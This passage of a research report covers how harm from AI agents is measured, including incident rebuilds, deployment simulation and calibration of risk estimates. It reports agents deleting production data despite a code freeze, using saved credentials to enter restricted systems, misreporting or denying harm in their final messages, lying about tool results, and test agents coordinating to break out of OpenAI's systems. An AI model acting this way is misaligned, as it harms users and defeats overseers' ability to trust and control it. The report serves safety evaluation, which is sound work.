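Letting developers decide after a session whether to share its log can also bias the data. They know by then how the session ended, and may not publish the log if the agent leaked a password. If developers publish 10% of harmless sessions but only 2% of harmful ones, the rate of harm in the published logs will be about five times too low. Reweighting the sample to match the wider population of developers wouldn't correct this, because selection depends on the outcome. Most of Tang and colleagues' sessions are published logs of this kind, so they may have this bias. The sessions from the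 opt-in logging tool are less prone to it if developers opted in beforehand and didn't remove anything later.

Consent can be hard for outsiders to assess. Anthropic has published transcripts of 1,250 interviews with professionals on the basis of their consent, but Tianshi Li (2026) points out that it has not disclosed the full consent process. Agent logs present a further difficulty, because a user can't consent on behalf of a patient or colleague whose information appears in them.

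### Should companies keep more?

Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep records for incident investigators that would include sensitive material voluntary reports usually leave out, such as the agent's written reasoning or its browser history. Without this material, an investigator may not be able to tell how a planted instruction got past the agent's defences. Similarly, Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of 27% of their episodes from the conversation. They suggest recording snapshots of the project as well, which would also let researchers rerun blocked actions in a sandbox.

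Time is another argument for keeping records. Had OpenAI deleted its logs after 30 days, the evidence of the Medicare breach might have been gone before anybody looked. (These were OpenAI's own test runs, so no customer's contract stood in the way.)

One argument against keeping complete archives of agent sessions is that they contain passwords, screenshots and other people's files. Project snapshots are even more sensitive. Deleting the logs protects everyone who appears in them, including people who never consented. Access controls and redaction reduce the risk, but Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these are enough without a formal privacy guarantee. Their experiment was on summaries, which reveal much less than the logs themselves.

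Keeping full logs only for suspicious sessions is probably a reasonable compromise for finding the causes of harm, but calibration also requires data on all the other actions that could have caused harm. The company would therefore also need to keep a short record of every action, with the agent's estimate, the time, the outcome so far and a code for attaching later outcomes. This record needs no files or screenshots, so keeping it for a year is far easier to justify.

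If the definition of harm changes, a company can't reassess past events from a record that keeps only a summary such as "files opened: yes." OpenAI later added credentials to the list of what its agent had retrieved from the Medicare portal, a correction it could not have made from that summary alone.

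## Studies that join deployment records to controlled tests

Deployment records come from real situations but can't show what would have happened under other conditions. Researchers can test that in a sandbox, but usually with invented situations. In 2026, two research teams ran controlled tests on situations taken from deployment. One rebuilt incidents from public reports, and the other, at OpenAI, had an unreleased model continue real conversations.

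### Rebuilding an incident with and without the hazard

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that turns an incident report into an experiment. Incident reports usually give a cause, which for the Replit deletion is a database shared between the agent's development work and the live site. Rebuilding the incident once can't test that explanation, because an agent might do the same damage without the shared database. Wang and colleagues therefore build each incident twice, with the reported hazard and without it.

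The Replit rebuild is a code repository in an offline container. The user reports that a search for executives is broken in a demo application, and the system prompt imposes a code freeze. According to the README, the preview, test and production versions use the same database. The test setup recreates a table in that database, so an agent that fixes the search and runs `make test` to check its work wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests create their table in a temporary database, while the broken search, the freeze and the reason for running the tests stay the same.

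After each session, a program checks whether the production rows are still there and writes the label without using the agent's account. Across all the rebuilds, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, so labels based on its reports would have missed more than half of the harmful sessions.

For a model $M$, the experiment estimates the effect of the hazard:

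$$\tau_M = P(\text{harm} \mid do(\text{hazard})) - P(\text{harm} \mid do(\text{no hazard}))$$

Here $do$ means that the researcher adds or removes the hazard instead of looking for projects that happen to have it. Real projects whose tests use the live database may also lack backups or give agents too many permissions. A researcher who only compares logs could blame the test settings for damage that these other weaknesses caused.

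The estimate is only as good as the two copies, so Wang and colleagues set five conditions:

| Condition | How they check it |
|---|---|
| The hazard can cause the harm | A deliberately reckless script triggers the state check |
| The harm can't happen without the hazard | The same script does no harm in the control |
| The copies differ only in the hazard | A program compares their files, tools and prompts |
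| Ordinary work leads to the hazard | A model from another company walks through the task |
| The details match the report | Each element is tied to a sentence in the report, and neutral defaults fill the gaps |

If two versions of a rebuild differ only in whether the hazard is present, and the harm is possible only when it is, the difference between their harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in that rebuild. Whether the estimate also applies to the original incident depends on how the agent reaches the hazard and how closely the rebuild matches the incident report.

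The control must be harmless enough that even a reckless script can't do the damage there, so an ordinary agent will almost never do it either. A harm rate near zero in the control is therefore mostly evidence that the builders made the control properly, and $\tau_M$ nearly equals the harm rate with the hazard present.

In the Replit rebuild, the models wiped the rows in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Wang and colleagues assess such differences with Fisher's exact test. If seven harms occurred across 15 incident and 15 control sessions, and the hazard made no difference, all seven would fall in incident sessions only about 0.3% of the time. One model's three runs per condition are too few for this test. Even if all three incident sessions and no control sessions ended in harm, that split would happen by chance 5% of the time, which just misses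 the threshold for significance, so most of the evidence comes from pooling models.

### From 253 reports to 108 rebuilds

Language models did most of the searching and checking. They searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and checked each against the most detailed source they could open, such as the company's own investigation or the victim's account. Of the 253 incidents they collected, the sources confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of these, a headline said that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error. Because about three in ten records needed correcting, counts of incidents by date or by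 model may contain errors.

An incident qualified for a rebuild only if it involved harm from an action the agent chose. Wang and colleagues sorted the 199 qualifying incidents into 38 classes by setting and cause, such as coding agents that act on the wrong target. They selected the one or two best-documented incidents from each class, then added others from the same classes. They made 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents, and each rebuild cost $3.28 on average, including the test runs.

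The hours experts spent writing each task limited earlier sandboxes. A price of $3.28 per starting state nearly removes that obstacle, since 30,000 of them would cost about $98,000. But there aren't 30,000 reported incidents to rebuild, so the limit becomes the number of harms that people have noticed and described.

### How often the models repeated the mistake

Each of five models ran three times in every condition. These are the shares of sessions that ended in the harm:

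| Model | With the hazard | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% |

The zeros are rounded. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, did harm in one of its 549 control sessions.

The headline result is that ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its rebuilds. This doesn't mean that the five models repeated 89% of the mistakes. In 51 of the 108 rebuilds, none of them did any harm. Wang and colleagues then had other models read the transcripts of those 51, and either ran older and weaker models on the same rebuild or changed the rebuild and tried again:

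| When the harm occurred | Rebuilds |
|---|---|
| In the main runs with the five models | 57 (53%) |
| Only with older or weaker models | 23 (21%) |
| Only after changes to the rebuild | 16 (15%) |
| Never | 12 (11%) |

The second round could only raise the share, because it reran only the rebuilds that had produced no harm. The only changes allowed were giving the agent more turns, adding a product detail stated in the report, or removing something absent from the report. The controls got the same changes. The 89% therefore means that nearly all the reports describe something an agent can do. The 53% is the better guide to what the five models still do.

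In the Replit rebuild, the pooled rate combines models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in six sessions or in 60 later repeats. GPT-5.6-sol wiped nothing in three sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the rows in one of three. Since the overall rate was "about half", Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash must have caused most of the wipes. An estimate of 50% would be much too high for GPT-5.6-luna on this task and probably much too low for Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

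A rebuild of the Medicare breach gave a more uniform result. The models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted part of a copied statistics portal in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions.

Another experiment comes close to measuring the probability of harm for a single history and action. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, cut each one just before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times. In at least 160 sessions, the model did harm in three or more of the five repeats. Only 14 were rare slips. A risk estimate of 5% would have been far too low at most of these points, although nobody asked the agents for an estimate. All of these sessions had ended in harm, so the same experiment on ordinary sessions would give much lower figures.

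A judge model reviewed 164 harmful sessions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and found that an earlier tool output had revealed the hazard in 64 of them. The agent's own text did not mention the hazard before the harmful action in any of the 164. A risk estimate from such an agent would probably have been too low, even if the agent was well calibrated on the hazards it did identify.

### Why 18–33% is not a rate of harm in use

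As in OSGuard, every incident session contains a hazard, so the result is the chance of harm when a hazard is present. No incident report records how often such hazards occur in ordinary work.

The average also depends on the mix of rebuilds. Each class of incident supplies one or two, so rare and common kinds of accident get similar weight. Tools that were malicious or had changed after approval caused harm in 49–73% of sessions, depending on the model, while text with planted instructions caused harm in 0–28%. Leaving out the 13 rebuilds with malicious or altered tools lowers the overall range from 18–33% to 14–28%.

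Harm rates vary widely between rebuilds, so 18% does not describe a typical one. Wang and colleagues reran 15 of them at least 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. The model did harm in every run of four rebuilds and in no run of five others. Rating every session at 18% might be calibrated for this collection, but it would have no resolution, meaning it would not distinguish riskier sessions from safer ones. Across all the rebuilds, differences between situations account for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models for only 2%.

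The rate of harm depends on safeguards too. Some rebuilds also ran with one to three defences taken from the report or the vendor's later fix, such as separate production credentials or a confirmation step. With these defences, harm occurred in 1–7% of sessions, depending on the model.

Selective labels appeared even in the sandbox for the sixth model tested, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies to 30 of the rebuilds, and a setup error removed another 15. On the remaining 63, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15–35% for the other five models. The comparison is fair for those 63, but nobody knows what Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have done in the 30 that the filter stopped, which may well be the ones that looked most dangerous.

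### Details that the reports leave out

News stories rarely include the system prompt, the model's version or the conversation before the mistake. The builders, which are language models, fill these gaps with neutral defaults. Any of the missing details could have affected the agent's decision.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the builder by having GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent, harm occurred at similar rates, in 11 of 30 incident sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the originals, and in no control sessions for either. But the two versions agreed on whether the harm recurred for only six of the 11 incidents, hardly better than a coin toss. Some of this disagreement is chance, since each rebuild had three sessions. Still, the average over many rebuilds seems fairly robust, while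 the result for a single incident may depend on who rebuilt it.

Of the 12 rebuilds that never produced harm, seven are deletions or cloud operations whose reports include the destructive command but little about what led up to it. A failed rebuild therefore isn't evidence that the report is false.

Some of the successful rebuilds have faults too. In seven of them, the control differs from the incident condition in more than the hazard, so part of the difference in harm may come from something other than the hazard. In two others, a malicious mail server copies every message, so any email the agent sends counts as harm, and the result reflects the server more than the agent. The review process is strict but imprecise. It rejected all eight builds known to be faulty, but also 11 of 18 sound ones.

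Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to real products. Wang and colleagues tested two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Claude Code, on ten recreations of destructive actions. Each did harm in three of 30 sessions, compared with three and four of 30 for the same models in the simpler test software. All the harm in the products came from one recreation, in which the agent copies files that are only empty placeholders for documents stored in iCloud and then deletes the originals. The products ran without approval prompts, so the comparison leaves out the person who would normally be watching.

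Models might also recognise a famous incident from their training data and avoid repeating it. Three models given the opening of each rebuild named the right incident in only 12 of 108 cases, and those 12 produced harm about as often as the rest. This doesn't rule out that models recognised the rebuilds as tests. A model could easily identify a tidy repository with a code freeze as a likely evaluation, even if its training data never mentioned Replit.

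Some incidents are too large to reproduce in full. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's test agents coordinated on a shared message board and then broke out through weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems. Wang and colleagues could copy only the board. They put 70 agents in separate containers and gave only half of them the keys needed to finish their tasks. Eleven of the 35 agents without keys posted requests for help when the configuration listed a board, but no agents posted when it listed a read-only server instead. The outcome label is therefore an early sign, like an exposed password, because the experiment did not reproduce the harm that made the incident famous.

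### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Reports start from situations that went wrong, whereas OpenAI's method starts from ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
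3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, have a language model grade the replies, and use the share it flags as the prediction.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The comparison after release is the most useful part, because it lets the developer find out if the forecast was wrong. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it forecast the rates of 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned.

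These figures omit much of OpenAI's traffic. The main study covers only ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the API, Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts and the later rates come from the same traffic, so the comparison is fair, but it does not test how well the method works for agents in companies.

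### How good the forecasts were

The simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where its real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The baseline, a set of prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them, did so in seven of them (54%).

The gap is less impressive than it first appears. Three of the baseline's six misses concern extremism, where no model produced a violation on the difficult prompts, so the baseline predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation got nine of ten directions right and the baseline seven. Developers also can't know before a release which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation got 20 directions right and the baseline 16.

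Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

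| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Using the previous model's rate as a forecast takes no extra work, and the simulation didn't beat it overall. OpenAI scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the number of cases later found. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, with a p-value of 0.66. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. The simulation's large success on lying about tools and its large failure on fabricated facts almost cancelled out.

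The simulation came closer to the observed rate than assuming no change did for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. This is roughly what one would expect, since assuming no change works well when rates change little.

OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the software and registered a second set on 20 April 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The second set gave a p-value of 0.20. The team later found that it had entered the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the free forecast look worse than it was. Correcting the error raised the p-value to 0.66. The final comparison with the difficult prompts also includes a correction that the team made after seeing the outcomes,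 so its p-value of 0.047 in the simulation's favour is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Why the largest errors came from the environment

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Such an error could occur because users of the new model write different messages, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product.

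To separate them, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate when model $X$ continues conversations from model $Y$, and $r(X)$ for the real rate after $X$'s release. The ratio of forecast to reality is then a product:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{different inputs}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{different environment}}$$

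The numerator and denominator of the first fraction use the same model and simulated environment, so only the conversations differ. In the second fraction, the conversations come from the same release, but the model ran in the simulation for one part and in the product for the other. The two errors can partly cancel if one is an overestimate and the other an underestimate.

A perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, differences in the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. OpenAI thinks this was mainly because it generated the simulated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem it has since fixed. Differences in tool results are harder to fix, because a web search returns different pages a month later, and a model that gets an unexpected error may behave differently from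 one that gets an answer.

OpenAI sees this as good news, because engineers can improve a copy more easily than they can predict what users will type. That seems right for chat, but copying a coding agent's environment means copying repositories, permissions and live databases, which is the same problem sandbox designers have.

While a single model was in use, a behaviour's rate often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept changing the system prompt. Recent conversations may therefore make better starting points than old ones. For the same reason, a behaviour's "real rate" is an average over a particular few weeks.

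### Coding agents with simulated tools

OpenAI tried the method on agents by having GPT-5.5 continue about 120,000 Codex sessions that its own employees had run with GPT-5.4. To keep the then-unreleased GPT-5.5 off live systems, another language model wrote the tools' responses. That model could look up the original session, run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, search a database of past tool calls, and read (but not change) network services.

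OpenAI then showed a judge model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. The team had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so carelessness by the judge doesn't fully explain the result, although a stronger judge might still find differences.

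As another check, OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation of its own sessions. The rates of misbehaviour were just about within the error bars of the real ones. This tests how well the simulator imitates the tools, but not how well it forecasts a new model's behaviour. A new model may take actions the old one never tried, such as running a destructive command, and the original session then gives the simulator little information about how the tools would respond.

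OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, simulating more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. It reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A ratio like this is probably more trustworthy than either model's flag rate, since some of the simulation's errors affect both models.

### Whether the model can tell

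Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own runs as real use or evaluation. It labelled as evaluations 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and 98.9–100% of the runs from ordinary test suites. Its reasoning included explicit remarks about being tested in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% in a set of tests for scheming.

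The method is clearly better than a hand-built sandbox on this point, but the figures are for chat, where the model sees little besides a real user's words. An agent that explores its surroundings has more chances to notice something odd, such as server responses that are too neat.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so the company repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, predictions based on the public data correctly identified which would misbehave less. That is better than chance but not reliable enough to choose between models with similar rates of misbehavior.

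Public chat data gives the worst predictions for the behaviours agent researchers most need to predict. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours closest to agent work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, as for the rest. The overall average error of 2.44 would be impossible if both figures used the same calculation, but the 37 comes from raw ratios and a larger set of models, while the 2.44 uses a correction that reduces the influence of ratios based on very few cases. Larger errors for agent-like behaviours are plausible in any case, since about two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages.

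### A graded reply is not a harm

OpenAI's simulation predicts only a grader's verdicts on single replies. Like the labels in telemetry, these verdicts describe behaviour rather than damage, and false alarms can outnumber real cases when the behaviour is rare.

Because the same graders read the conversations before and after release, their mistakes can make the forecast look better. Suppose a grader flags 10 in every 100,000 replies for a behaviour that never occurs. It will report the same rate before and after release, and the forecast will appear perfect. The check after release tests whether the simulation predicts what the graders will flag, so the graders' accuracy needs a separate check.

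OpenAI also doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Many of the harms that matter for agents could be that rare.

### What each design is missing

| | ROGUE-AI | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A public report of an incident | A random sample of real conversations |
| How often hazards occur | The researcher decides | As often as in the sampled traffic |
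| Label | A program inspects files, rows or sent mail | A language model grades a reply |
| What the result estimates | The chance of harm once the hazard is present | The frequency of a graded behaviour |
| Check against later use | None | The same graders on the released model |

ROGUE-AI provides data on consequences but not frequencies, and OpenAI's simulation provides only frequencies. Neither is enough to check whether an agent's 5% risk estimate is right for ordinary work. Their results, 18–33% and 35 in 100,000, measure different things, so averaging them would make no sense.

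The Codex simulation comes closest to combining deployment records with controlled tests. Its sessions are a random sample of those for which OpenAI had the complete code, and many commands really run in a copy of the project. A program could inspect that copy afterwards, as ROGUE-AI does, and record lost files or a rewritten version history at roughly the rate they occur in deployment. Damage outside the copy would still be guesswork. For example, if the project's tests connected to a live database, whether the customer table was deleted would depend on what the language model simulating the tools generated.

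## Turning outcome data into calibrated probabilities

Once actions are labeled with their outcomes, an agent can learn to forecast those outcomes. Experiments in 2026 suggest that this training works when the outcome is common in the training data. Harm is rare in ordinary use, so someone must also correct the forecasts an agent learned to make in a sandbox before applying them to real projects.

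### Rewarding an agent for good forecasts

The clearest evidence comes from an October 2026 study in which Hathidara trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. At every step the agent writes its next action and a number from 0 to 100, its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. It makes six attempts at each training task. Each attempt ends in success ($Y=1$) or failure ($Y=0$), and that result becomes the label for every step of the attempt. A stated confidence $c$ then earns

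$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

which is the Brier score turned round so that higher is better. In an attempt that fails, saying 80% earns 0.36 and saying 20% earns 0.96. An agent that fails four attempts in five earns the most on average by saying 20%.

The main experiment used ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward and tested each trained agent on 128 new tasks:

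| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Average confidence, all steps | 47.5% | 8.2–16.3% |
| Success among the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 56–66% |
| Ranking of early steps, across tasks | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Ranking of early steps, within one task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

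The ranking figures are the chance that a step from a successful attempt has higher confidence than a step from a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Early" means the first three steps.

Hathidara points out that much of the large drop in calibration error comes from the agent learning the base rate. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, while the untrained agent's average confidence was almost 50%. A forecaster that always gave the base rate would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores. Ranking performance over all steps is also easy to inflate, since the trained agents all rank steps less well than a rule that simply lowers confidence as an attempt goes on.

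The results from the early steps are more convincing, because the length of the attempt reveals almost nothing about the outcome at that point. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent's most likely answer at the first step was exactly 50% every time. After training, the agent could partly tell from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it didn't get detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, that ability did improve in the first few steps, but a control experiment didn't establish that the calibration reward was responsible.

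This weakness may matter less when predicting harm. In the rebuilt incidents, differences between situations accounted for 75% of the variation in harm rates, so an agent that learned only which projects are dangerous would have most of the information it needs to predict harm.

Two other features of the experiment would be a problem. Two of the four rewards include a bonus for confidences near 50%, which keeps the agent from jumping to 0 or 100. In the simpler of these, the answer that earns the most when the true probability is $p$ is no longer $p$ but

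$$c = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4}$$

This makes no difference when the true probability is 50%, but for a harm with a true probability of 0.1%, the agent would score highest by saying 14%. The two versions without this bonus had about half the calibration error of the two with it.

Rare outcomes also provide very little information. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the untrained agent succeeded in only 0.9% of live attempts. Two or three test tasks had both a success and a failure, too few to show whether training had helped the agent tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. If harm occurred in 0.1% of attempts, 99.4% of the groups of six attempts would contain no harm, and each of those groups would push the estimate towards zero.

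All of this concerns task failure in simple simulated environments, not harm. In OSGuard, labeling runs by task success would have counted all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's damaging runs as good results. The method would work with any yes-or-no label, though. Hathidara compared six reward formulas on recorded WebShop runs. They performed about equally well, and all did far better than training without a calibration reward, so having outcome labels mattered more than the choice of formula.

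### Near misses in the search for a harm forecast

Nobody seems to have published the equivalent for harm, in which probabilities are stated before the actions and labels come from running them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They gave seven models recorded runs from two test environments, one for digital office work and one for household tasks, and asked whether the next action, or one up to five actions later, would break a safety rule. Each forecast has a label because the recordings include what followed.

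The forecasts are yes-or-no answers, so their calibration can't be measured. Accuracy was often fairly high even when a model missed many risky cases, because most actions are harmless and "no" is usually right. Several models also caught far fewer risks when they had to look beyond the current action, which is where an agent would need help, for example with a changed configuration file.

Even if an agent does less harm with a forecaster, the forecasts may be bad, because an agent that gets almost nothing done also breaks few rules. In a second experiment by Zhao and colleagues, one agent's actions had to pass a check of their forecast consequences, which raised its safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. Inverting the forecasts raised the score further, to 90.1, but the agent's task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

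Coding agents have made forecasts that real execution then checked. In the system built by Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, the agent predicts before each action whether the check it is about to run will pass, and marks the prediction as trusted or not. A trusted prediction earns $\alpha$ if it is right and costs $\gamma$ if it is wrong, where

$$\gamma = \alpha\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With $q$ at 80%, the penalty for a wrong prediction is four times the reward for a right one, so trusting raises the expected reward only if the agent has more than an 80% chance of being right. The mark is therefore a crude probability estimate. During training, the share of correct predictions rose from 44% to 69%. The labels are test results, but a researcher could instead check the system's state for damage.

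Other projects do produce probabilities, with weaker labels. The risk score in *NEXUS* (2026) starts from nine features of an agent's plan, such as whether it contains irreversible steps. A standard method called Platt scaling then turns the raw score $s$ into a probability:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the values that make the probabilities fit the labels best. Fitting them cut the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5, but the benchmark had only 428 synthetic cases, and only about 64 of those were left for the final test.

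Rescaling of this kind corrects the monitor's stated probabilities without making it better at spotting danger. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simulation using isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases instead of an S-shaped curve. The calibration error fell by 94.5%, but the Brier score fell by only 9.3% because most of it came from uncertainty that rescaling can't remove.

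Language models can also forecast how often agents will succeed. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of models estimated agents' success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks, with a calibration error of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. On one benchmark, the largest error was for an agent that was better than any the panel had seen.

### Moving an estimate to a setting where harm is rarer

*CASEL* gives a mathematical guarantee about the average loss from the actions it lets through, but only if the calibration data come from the same distribution as the actions in deployment. Sandbox data almost never meet this condition because they include planted hazards.

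Take a monitor that is calibrated in a sandbox where 20% of actions are harmful, and move it to a company where 0.1% are. Suppose that in the sandbox it says 50% for a fifth of the harmful actions and a twentieth of the harmless ones. If the same shares hold at the company, the counts are:

| | Sandbox | Company |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful actions | 200 | 1,000 |
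| Harmful actions rated 50% | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless actions rated 50% | 40 | 49,950 |
| Share of actions rated 50% that are harmful | 50% | 0.4% |

The monitor is exactly right in the sandbox and about 125 times too high at the company. Bayes' rule gives the correction for any estimate. Write $\pi$ for the base rate in the sandbox and $\pi'$ for the base rate at the company. An estimate $p$ becomes $p'$, where

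$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

In this example, the last fraction is about 1/250, so the odds of harm shrink by that factor:

| Estimate in the sandbox | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 3.5% |
| 99% | 28% |
| 99.9% | 80% |

An action whose risk should be estimated at 5% at the company would get about 93% in the sandbox. Most of the useful distinctions therefore fall in the top few percent of the sandbox scale. If a monitor outputs 99% when it should output 99.9%, the error is tiny in the sandbox, but the corrected estimate is 28% instead of 80%. Finding such an error takes thousands of sandbox actions that the monitor rates as almost certain to do harm.

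The correction also needs the company's base rate. If that rate is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the 50% estimate becomes 0.04%, and if it is 1%, the estimate becomes 3.9%. Uncertainty about the reporting rate alone can produce a range this wide.

Even with the right base rate, the correction rests on an assumption called label shift: harmful actions look the same to the monitor in both places, harmless actions do too, and only the mix differs. There are good reasons to doubt both halves. Researchers often build harmless cases as near-copies of the dangerous ones, like the safe twins used to test Caper, while ordinary work consists largely of reading and searching files. Planted hazards may also be easier to recognise than real ones. Here is what happens to the actions rated 50% if only one half of the assumption fails:

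| At the company | Harmful, rated 50% | Harmless, rated 50% | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumption holds | 200 | 49,950 | 0.4% |
| Harmless actions look safer than in the sandbox | 200 | 500 | 29% |
| Harmful actions look safer than in the sandbox | 20 | 49,950 | 0.04% |

The same corrected estimate of 0.4% can be seventy times too low or ten times too high. Telemetry can help check the assumption about harmless actions, even without outcome labels. The company runs the monitor on its logs and measures the share of actions that receive an estimate of 50%. If the assumption holds, that share should be about 5%. If it is only 0.07%, as in the second row, the harmless actions look different and the correction is wrong.

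But the count isn't enough to detect the problem in the third row, where the monitor rates 49,970 actions at 50% instead of 50,150. Chance could easily produce that difference in a million actions. Harmful actions are too rare to change the overall distribution of scores, so checking whether they look different requires labeled examples of real ones.

More elaborate methods weight each calibration case by how typical it is of the new setting. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) does this for whole agent runs and also monitors for drift. Its tests include a working retrieval-and-tool loop but no private production traffic, so they don't show how well the weighting would work when moving from a sandbox to a company's own systems.

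### Building the rate up from hazards

A different approach avoids asking whether harmful actions look alike. It lists the hazards $k$ that can turn ordinary work into damage, and adds up their contributions:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_k P(\text{hazard}_k) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{hazard}_k)$$

Suppose one session in 500 takes place in a project whose tests are configured to use the live database, and agents wipe customer data in 25% of those sessions. This hazard then leads to wiped customer data in one session in 2,000 overall.

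The two factors come from different sources. Telemetry or a scan of the projects can show how many sessions have test settings that point at a live database. A sandbox can show how often the agent runs the tests anyway. ROGUE-AI measured a rate of this kind and found harm in 18–33% of its incident sessions. Incident reports help build the list of hazards.

If the agent also updates such a figure as it learns more, its estimates have resolution as well as calibration. Before it has read anything, its estimate for the session should be one in 2,000. Once it sees the live database's address in the settings, it knows the hazard is present and the estimate should jump, to about 25% if the agent usually sees the address in the sandbox runs too. If the settings name a temporary database, the estimate should drop to almost zero.

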